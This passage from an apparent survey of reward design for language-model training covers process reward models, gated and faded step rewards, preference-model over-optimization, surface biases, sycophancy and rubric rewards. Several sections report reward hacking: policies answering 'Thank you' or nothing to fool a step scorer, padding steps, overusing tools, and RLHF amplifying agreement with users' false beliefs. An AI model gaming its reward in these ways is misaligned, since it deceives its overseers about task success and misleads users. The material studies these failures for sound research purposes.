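| 1. Planning | 0.8 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| 2. Planning | 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3. Planning | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. Solving | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 5. Solving | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 6. Solving | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards reinforces the first two planning lines and discourages every line of the solution. In Cheng's experiments, policies trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem.

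Cheng and colleagues use the minimum instead. If w is the worst step, the credit for step t is

G(t) = min(r(t), …, r(n)) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing because they cannot change the minimum. Padding a solution doesn't increase the reward, since an extra step can never raise the minimum. The trainer implements this by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The rest of the training code stays the same.

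Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer check | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, minimum rule | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
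| PRM, minimum rule, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Under the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, well below the untrained model's. Under the minimum rule, the PRM did about as well as the answer check and reached the same accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% as many training steps. Adding a few answers helped all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the five-point lead over the answer check comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23, and is under one point on the other four. For the other two models, the lead is spread more evenly across the tests.

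The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used only the PRM, the PRM's reward eventually rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, in one case at step 270. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for such a line can't take into account that no solution follows. The accuracies in the table come from the best checkpoint saved during training, and a team without answers to test against would not have known when to stop.

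The baseline caused another failure. When the trainer compared each step with the average step score of the other rollouts, solutions with many steps did worse than equally good short ones. The policy learned to write each solution as one very long step, so the PRM had no separate steps to distinguish. Cheng's team fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

Including answers for a tenth of the problems kept the main runs stable, but it does not guarantee stability. Another run, with the process reward given twice the weight, collapsed within five updates, soon after the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions with correct answers. These solutions passed the answer check, and the PRM's training data had contained nothing like them.

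### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal and colleagues leave the answer check in control wherever it distinguishes between rollouts. If a group contains both successes and failures, their method, VeriGate, uses ordinary GRPO advantages and ignores the PRM. If every rollout fails, it switches to step scores:

A(i, j) = [ c(i, j) − mean(c) ] / std(c)

where c(i, j) is the sum of the PRM's scores from step j to the end of rollout i. If every rollout succeeds, the PRM stays off, because the policy can already solve the problem.

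Agrawal and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests. They also trained versions that had no gate and used the PRM on every prompt. The table gives averages over the six tests.

| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only (ordinary GRPO) | 24.8% | |
| Product of the PRM's scores, one number per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
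| Sums of later PRM scores, a number for each step (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The gate mattered far more than how the PRM's scores were assigned to tokens. Even a single product of the scores for each solution nearly matched VeriGate when the gate was used. Both versions did worse without the gate than training on the answer check alone.

The overall gain is smaller than the 20% in the paper's abstract, which is an average of relative improvements and comes mostly from one test. In absolute terms, VeriGate gained 3.0 points over ordinary GRPO with the smaller model and 1.6 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, only 1.2 points below VeriGate.

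The gate uses the PRM only on problems that the policy cannot solve, but Agrawal's measurements show that the PRM's scores track correctness less well on harder problems. A poor signal may still be better than none, and the gate at least limits the harm it can do. But the paper's proof that VeriGate resists some forms of reward hacking covers only changes that shift or rescale every score in a group equally. It does not cover padding, because extra steps raise one rollout's sums relative to the others.

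Scoring both policies with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, shows the hacking more clearly. The policy trained on the product of PRM scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM it had trained on but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of one PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this test, so it shows that VeriGate reduced exploitation but doesn't show that it helped the policy solve more problems.

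### Fading out the step reward

A designer can also use step rewards early in training and then remove them. In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu tested this on movie-trailer editing in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. Depending on the task, their agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, selected shots, ordered them, trimmed them, or added sound and transitions to a rough edit. The last task, Fine Cut, took the untrained model 87 turns on average.

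Editing is partly a matter of taste, but these tasks still have reference answers, taken from the released trailers. A program scores shot selection and ordering against the reference. For Fine Cut, a judge model provides the whole outcome score, 40% of it with the reference in view and 60% without. A different model scores each turn, and the advantage of turn t in rollout i is

A(i, t) = A_outcome(i) + λ · A_process(i, t)

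The process term compares a turn's score with the scores at the same turn number in the other rollouts. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates, and another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | Fixed step reward | Faded step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Fine Cut score | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per rollout | 52 | 166 | 100 |
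| Rollouts that ran out of budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent had learned to inspect more frames, reason at greater length and call more tools. These are good habits in an editor, but the agent overdid them and ran out of budget in 44.1% of rollouts. The process term did not directly penalize failing to finish, because it only compared turns at the same position.

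Fading kept much of the early benefit, mainly on Fine Cut. On the three shorter tasks, it averaged 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long tasks benefit more because their rollouts mix good and bad turns. A judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative, compared with 9% to 12% negative on the other tasks. Giving every turn in a rollout the same advantage therefore credits or blames many Fine Cut turns wrongly.

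The team chose the fading period after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A designer with a new task would need an outcome measure to choose when to fade, and Fine Cut had only 26 validation tasks.

### Asking one question about each step

In long agent tasks, some methods can also assign credit to steps without a step scorer. GiGPO (Feng et al.) looks for states that several rollouts reach, such as the same page of a shopping site, and compares how those rollouts turned out. If the rollouts that clicked one product from that page succeeded more often, that click gets more credit. GraphGPO extends the idea to a graph of visited states. Neither method adds information when states never recur, as is normal in prose.

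Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get step credit from a general model instead. Their method, DM-PRM, appeared in November 2026. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The model reads the task and the log of the episode and, for every step, answers whether that step made progress toward completing the task. The researchers did not train it or give it any step labels. The new advantage of step k in rollout i is

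A(i, k) = A_RL(i, k) + w · c(i, k)

c(i, k) = [ p(i, k) − μ ] / max(σ, 0.1)

A_RL is the advantage from the existing method, such as GRPO, and w is a weight. p is the model's probability that the step made progress, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities over all steps of all rollouts for the task. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from becoming large credits. Each step receives credit only for its own score, so this is not potential-based shaping and can change which policy training produces.

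Fan's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table shows success rates. The ALFWorld tests used rooms seen during training.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 73.8% |
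| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 75.9% |

In unseen rooms, the gain over GRPO was even larger, from 63.7% to 92.9%. Part of the explanation is that in the first iteration, every rollout failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups, but the step credits still separated useful actions from useless ones.

The comparison with GRPO overstates the need for the scorer. GiGPO alone achieved 20 of the 23.7 points gained on ALFWorld, and GraphGPO alone did slightly better on WebShop than GRPO with DM-PRM. Adding DM-PRM to GiGPO or GraphGPO gained only 2 to 5 points. It also lowered some scores, such as GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, which fell from 81.1% to 67.8%.

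The formula needed a change for WebShop. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong thing, so the model gives its purchases low scores. In the first iteration, searches averaged 0.46 and purchases 0.08, compared with 0.20 over all steps. If σ is 0.2, an average search gets a credit of +1.3 and an average purchase gets −0.6. These credits reward browsing and discourage buying, although the agent can only succeed by buying something. When the team used this plain group average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less.

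Fan and colleagues therefore replaced μ with the average for the same kind of action, so that a purchase is compared only with other purchases. A purchase scored 0.15 gets −0.25 under the plain average but +0.35 when other purchases average 0.08. The credits for each kind of action add up to zero in every group, so they no longer favor one kind over another, and the outcome reward determines how often the agent should buy. ALFWorld did not need the change, because the actions that complete a household task already scored above average. A designer can check whether task-completing actions score above average from the first batch of rollouts, before any training.

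An experiment with a cruder scorer shows how easily an agent can exploit step rewards. The team replaced the model's answer with a rule that gave a reward of 1 to every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule but did not advance the task. After 60 iterations it succeeded in 11.4% of episodes, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM.

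DM-PRM still needs an outcome check. The model can see from the last line of the log whether the episode succeeded, and the WebShop question includes an instruction to use that fact when judging earlier steps. On ALFWorld, the type of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, so the model was not simply repeating the result. However, the experiments test how well it distributes credit for a known outcome, so it is unclear how well it would judge steps when nobody knows whether the attempt succeeded.

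The questions also contain a good deal of human guidance. Under the ALFWorld wording, opening an unsearched place counts as progress, and returning to a searched one without a reason does not. The team chose the final WebShop wording from four candidates. Most of the evaluation goals in the main WebShop test had also appeared in training, but DM-PRM also outperformed GRPO on a separate set of new goals.

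### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation gives the policy a signal for every token without scoring steps. The policy, called the student, generates a rollout. At each token, a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities from the same preceding text, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) cites a report by the Qwen team that this method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning.

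The signal depends on how well the teacher judges the student's rollouts. Zhao and colleagues tried using a frozen copy of the untrained editing model, given extra information, as the teacher. When they gave the teacher the reference answers, the student's overall score hardly changed, from 0.284 to 0.277. When they gave it suggestions for each turn, written by a stronger model, the score collapsed to 0.044. The student's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and it stopped after 12 turns on average instead of 42. With the suggestions, the teacher's probabilities differed much more from the student's, which produced far larger updates, but the team did not establish whether this caused the collapse.

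## Scalar preference models for tasks without a checkable answer

Most of the step rewards that worked in training relied on a measure of the final result. Advice and prose usually have no checkable answer, so human judgment has usually served as that measure. Most people can choose the better of two letters, though few could consistently score a letter out of 10. A scalar preference model learns from many such choices, so it needs neither a reference answer nor written criteria.

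### From comparisons to a score

Most of these models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For each comparison in the training data, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model scores two replies to the tenant with the deposit problem at 2 and 1. From the gap of 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first reply.

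| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training changes the gap in proportion to how surprising the annotator's choice was. It pushes to widen the gap with a strength of 0.27 if the first reply wins, and to narrow it with a strength of 0.73 if the second wins.

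The score doesn't record why annotators preferred a reply. Suppose the first reply is accurate but blunt, the second is warm but gives the wrong deadline, and seven of ten annotators prefer the first. The best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all ten annotators were torn and leaned slightly toward the first reply, or if seven lawyers were certain the first was better and three tenants were certain the second was. The label also doesn't show whether a reply won on accuracy, tone or length.

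Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. Annotators with different standards can, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. The fitted scores then average over the disagreement.

### Over-optimization

A policy trained on these scores learns to write what the reward model rates highly, which may not be what people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the two diverge. Human ratings throughout the experiment would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement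 learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which equals 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. The team chose the first formula based on data up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000.

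Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model. Penalizing that divergence had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

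Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, just by a smaller amount. The decline requires errors that are concentrated where optimization leads the policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The policy writes a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but puts the poor one first. Applying best-of-N to this example gives:

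| N | Chance of choosing the poor answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.40 |

With few samples, selecting the answer that the reward model scores highest mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. A larger set of samples is more likely to include the poor answer that the reward model always scores highest. Testing the reward model on a few ordinary responses would probably miss this fault because the poor answer is so rare.

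The curve does not always take this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every response still ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-N does no harm. It also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

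### What newer studies add

Gao's team found no clean rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, response qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, and K is the permitted divergence. The gain in true reward, Δ, satisfies

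Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed what it would get by picking the best relevant response among those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Even if p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

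The theory also suggests that the divergence budget K should grow roughly with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. A larger increase risks over-optimization, and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers did not use human preferences or train a policy. They also used the gold model's scores to find each peak, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

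Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that policies trained by DPO and similar methods follow Gao's reinforcement-learning formula, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Collecting new feedback during training is more promising. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly retrained the reward model on updated preferences and found that over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round. Some ways of initializing the policy in each round often left it unable to recover from early over-optimization.

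### Length and other surface features

Reward models often learn to favor features that accompany good responses without making them good. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) isolated five of these: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, for example by padding a short answer about the benefits of exercise with redundant phrases. For each feature, the researchers compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of responses.

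The study tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. These models preferred the padded version in 60.1% of cases and the list version in 89.5%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. A high preference rate isn't always a bias, since people also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time.

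The training data contain weaker versions of some of these preferences, so training can amplify a slight tendency in the data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average and with people's choices at −0.12.

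Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the response with an exaggerated feature was labeled as worse. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was large for vagueness and jargon but only 3.4 points for length. On flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already chosen flattering responses less often than people did. Training against a feature without first checking how people judge it can therefore make the reward model less accurate.

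### Flattery and false beliefs

Flattery does more harm when it confirms a mistake. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The paper also reports that Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how optimization strengthens this tendency. Ideal training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies each response's probability by exp(β·r), up to a constant, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of optimization. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and β is 2. Training then multiplies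 the odds of agreement by e, which raises the rate of agreement to 54%. If agreeing responses scored 0.5 lower instead, the rate would fall to 14%.

One study tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. A language model wrote 64 responses to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N became more likely to choose a response that agreed with the user on those prompts, and less likely to do so on the rest. Using the same reward model can therefore make a policy less honest on some questions and more honest on others.

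Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But the trainer must know which beliefs are false and detect when a response endorses them. They did not train a policy with this penalty, and they warn that a policy could exploit errors in the detector.

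### ARGO: turning a reward model into a rubric

These experiments can only find biases that researchers already suspect. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2026) introduces Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method that searches more broadly by describing a reward model's preferences in words. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. A rubric earns a higher reward the more closely the judge's preference probabilities match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the best ones, and its prompt is rewritten after each round using the results.

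Sodhi's team applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One was trained on data from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the first model listed accuracy fourth, after relevance, concrete deliverables and proactive help. According to the rubric, deliverables were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and the reward model seemed to give higher scores to responses that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident, and to penalize refusals to guess.

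The experts' rubric put accuracy second. It penalized invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. It also favored a direct answer over a list of options, and a specific question over a guess when information was missing. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so differences between the rubrics may not come only from differences between the people. Still, the rubrics suggest that a reward model trained on both groups' preferences would have to compromise on when a confident guess is better than a question, and its single score would not show that compromise.

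ARGO found a different problem in a reward model for web pages. The model was trained on people's judgments of appearance, and its rubric ranked layout and typography above whether the page worked. In one comparison, it preferred the better-looking page even though some of its buttons were broken.

The rubrics capture only part of what the reward model has learned. On held-out comparisons for ordinary users, the best reached about 76% accuracy, defined as agreement with the reward model. Rubrics trained on the raw human labels reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, but measuring accuracy against the reward model may also contribute to the gap. They have not yet tested whether editing a rubric and training a policy on it would remove an unwanted preference.

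### Reward models that write an assessment

Generative reward models avoid some of this opacity because they write an assessment before the score. Designers can read the assessment, but it may not give the real reasons for the score.

The Chinese company StepFun trained its 196-billion-parameter model, Step 3.5 Flash, with such a system. According to the *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) report, the reward model compares each rollout on a non-verifiable task with a fixed response to the same prompt. It reasons about the two and outputs its confidence that the rollout is better. The system converts this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses that as the reward. A rollout therefore earns its reward by beating the fixed response, rather than by matching it as it would the reference answers discussed so far.

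Comparing eight rollouts with one fixed response takes eight comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. But the win rate against a fixed response becomes less informative as the policy improves. Increasing a rollout's score gap over that response from 0 to 1 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only about 0.01. A designer may therefore have to replace the fixed response during training.

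StepFun added explicit rules for known weaknesses. A length penalty lowers the confidence score, and responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get a reward of zero. StepFun trained the reward model with reinforcement learning on human-style preference pairs, using a loss like the one for scalar models. If the reward model chose the right response for a bad reason, a second model, MetaRM, reduced its training reward. In an ablation over 200 training steps, adding MetaRM improved results on every benchmark, but only by 0.5% to 3%. The ablation doesn't test whether a generative reward model is better than a scalar one.

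StepFun used other rewards for tasks with reference answers or rubrics. For science and mathematics questions with reference answers, a language model that compared each solution with the reference did 2.0% better on average than a rule-based mathematics checker over 450 steps. For research reports, a judge marked each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. "Partly satisfied" marks often conflicted with experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the three categories into a binary reward.

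DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in a short final phase of R1's training, and it dropped scalar reward models altogether for the later *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, V4's policy also serves as a generative reward model that evaluates rollouts using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to write.

DeepSeek reports that this produces robust scores and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Its description of the method includes no ablation, so it is unclear how much the rubrics, the written reasoning and the joint training each contribute. Using one model to both write and judge is also risky, because a factual error the model has learned could lead it both to write a bad response and to score that response highly.

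### The case for keeping a scalar

A scalar model is much faster to run than a generative one. Lee and colleagues measured a hundredfold difference in time per solution between generative and discriminative models, which matters when a training run has to score millions of rollouts. The scalar model's main cost is the human comparisons it learns from, which developers can reuse.

A scalar preference model can also learn preferences that nobody has managed to write down. A reader may know which of two opening paragraphs is better without being able to say why, and the comparison still provides training data. Large reward models learn from millions of such judgments, while developers usually check a handwritten rubric against only a few. The part of a reward model's behavior that ARGO's rubrics miss may include some of these unwritten preferences, but it may also include noise and hard-to-describe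 biases.

Scalar reward models are sometimes closer to human judgment than general language models are. In the tests by Bharadwaj's team, language-model judges preferred the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and the scalar reward models stayed near the human rate. Scalar rewards have also worked in practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

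These advantages are greatest when optimization is limited and people keep providing new comparisons. A designer can also keep the scalar reward for judging taste and add separate checks for what it doesn't capture. For the web pages, Sodhi and colleagues suggest a second reward model or evaluation that tests whether the page works.

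## Scoring separate qualities of an answer with rubrics

A scalar preference score doesn't show which qualities a response lacks, whereas scoring each quality separately does. Separate scores also let the designer decide how much each quality should count. This approach requires choosing the qualities, judging each one and combining the results.

### Separate rewards for separate kinds of error

An early method split the reward both by quality and by position in the text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers, and each kind had its own reward model.

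| Kind of error | Unit scored | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

Each weighted reward goes to the last token of the unit it concerns. A relevant but false sentence without commas receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at its last token, so the penalty falls close to the false claim.

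Human raters found fewer errors of every kind in the new policy's answers than in those from a policy trained on an overall preference score. They preferred the new policy's answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. Annotators took about six minutes per question to give either kind of feedback. Models also learned the narrower judgments more easily. The completeness model agreed with human comparisons 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model.

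This experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the locations or the categories helped. A second experiment isolated the effect of location by training a model to avoid toxic text, with toxicity as the only category. The reward for each sentence was the drop it caused in a toxicity detector's score. These rewards add up to the whole-text reward plus a constant, as in potential-based shaping, so the model gains nothing by padding. The most toxic of four samples averaged 0.081 in toxicity, compared with 0.130 when the model received the detector's score only at the end.

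Multi-attribute reward models give a whole response a separate score for each quality, such as accuracy or politeness, and the trainer combines the scores in a weighted sum. The designer therefore has to decide how much accuracy a gain in politeness is worth. Small changes to such weights can matter a good deal, as Wu's team found when it varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed.

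| Weight on relevance | Text scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Giving relevance a higher weight made the policy quote the passages less, so its answers were shorter but less factual and less complete. Wu and colleagues present adjusting the weights as a way to tailor a model to different users. The weights shape the model's behavior even when a designer picks them casually.

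### Criteria written for each prompt

Wu's reward models score every answer for the same three types of error. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a separate list of criteria for each prompt. They built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science.

A language model first reads each question with its reference answer and writes the rubric, which has 7.5 criteria on average. Each criterion must make sense on its own, so that a judge can apply it without specialist knowledge. The model also labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. An essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, and an important one requires it to explain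 why doctors give only part of the calculated dose at first.

The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then writes 16 responses to the prompt. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the prompt, one response and the criteria, but not the reference answer. The content of the reference answer reaches the judge only through the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately, and the reward is

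r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The team set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit (holistic) aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation needs 16 judgments per prompt, and explicit aggregation needs about 120.

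GRPO then compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy as usual. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks exactly.

### A worked example

Suppose the tenant's question about the deposit has four criteria with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the policy writes four answers.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct legal deadline | 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
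| Applies the deadline to the tenant's dates | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Explains how to make a claim | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is polite and brief | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 12/12 | 7/12 | 7/12 | 2/12 |
| GRPO advantage | | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

B meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (5 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or about 0.58. C gets the law wrong but meets every other criterion, so it also scores 7/12. The group mean is 7/12 as well, so both answers get an advantage of zero. The policy learns nothing from either answer, even though the judge recorded what each one got right and wrong.

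A rubric usually grades the finished response. It gives more detail than a scalar preference score because it scores each quality separately, but it gives no credit to individual steps, and the trainer usually sums the scores into one number before the update. Every token of answer A therefore gets +1.41, regardless of which sentence stated the deadline. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes the method as scalar reinforcement learning with a reward that has interpretable parts. Some rubrics do grade steps. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats them as a separate class that requires a meaningful way to divide the work.

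### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal's team compared rubrics with two simpler rewards from the same judge: a direct score from 1 to 10, and a 1-to-10 score for how well the response compared with the reference answer. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method improved on the direct score by up to 31% in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it improved by 7%. The rubric's lead over the reference-based score was small.

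*Rubrics as Rewards* reports its best overall results with the holistic version, in which a judge reads the criteria and then gives an overall rating without using the weighted formula.

A further experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric methods in it used holistic aggregation.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct score | 23.9% |
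| Score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
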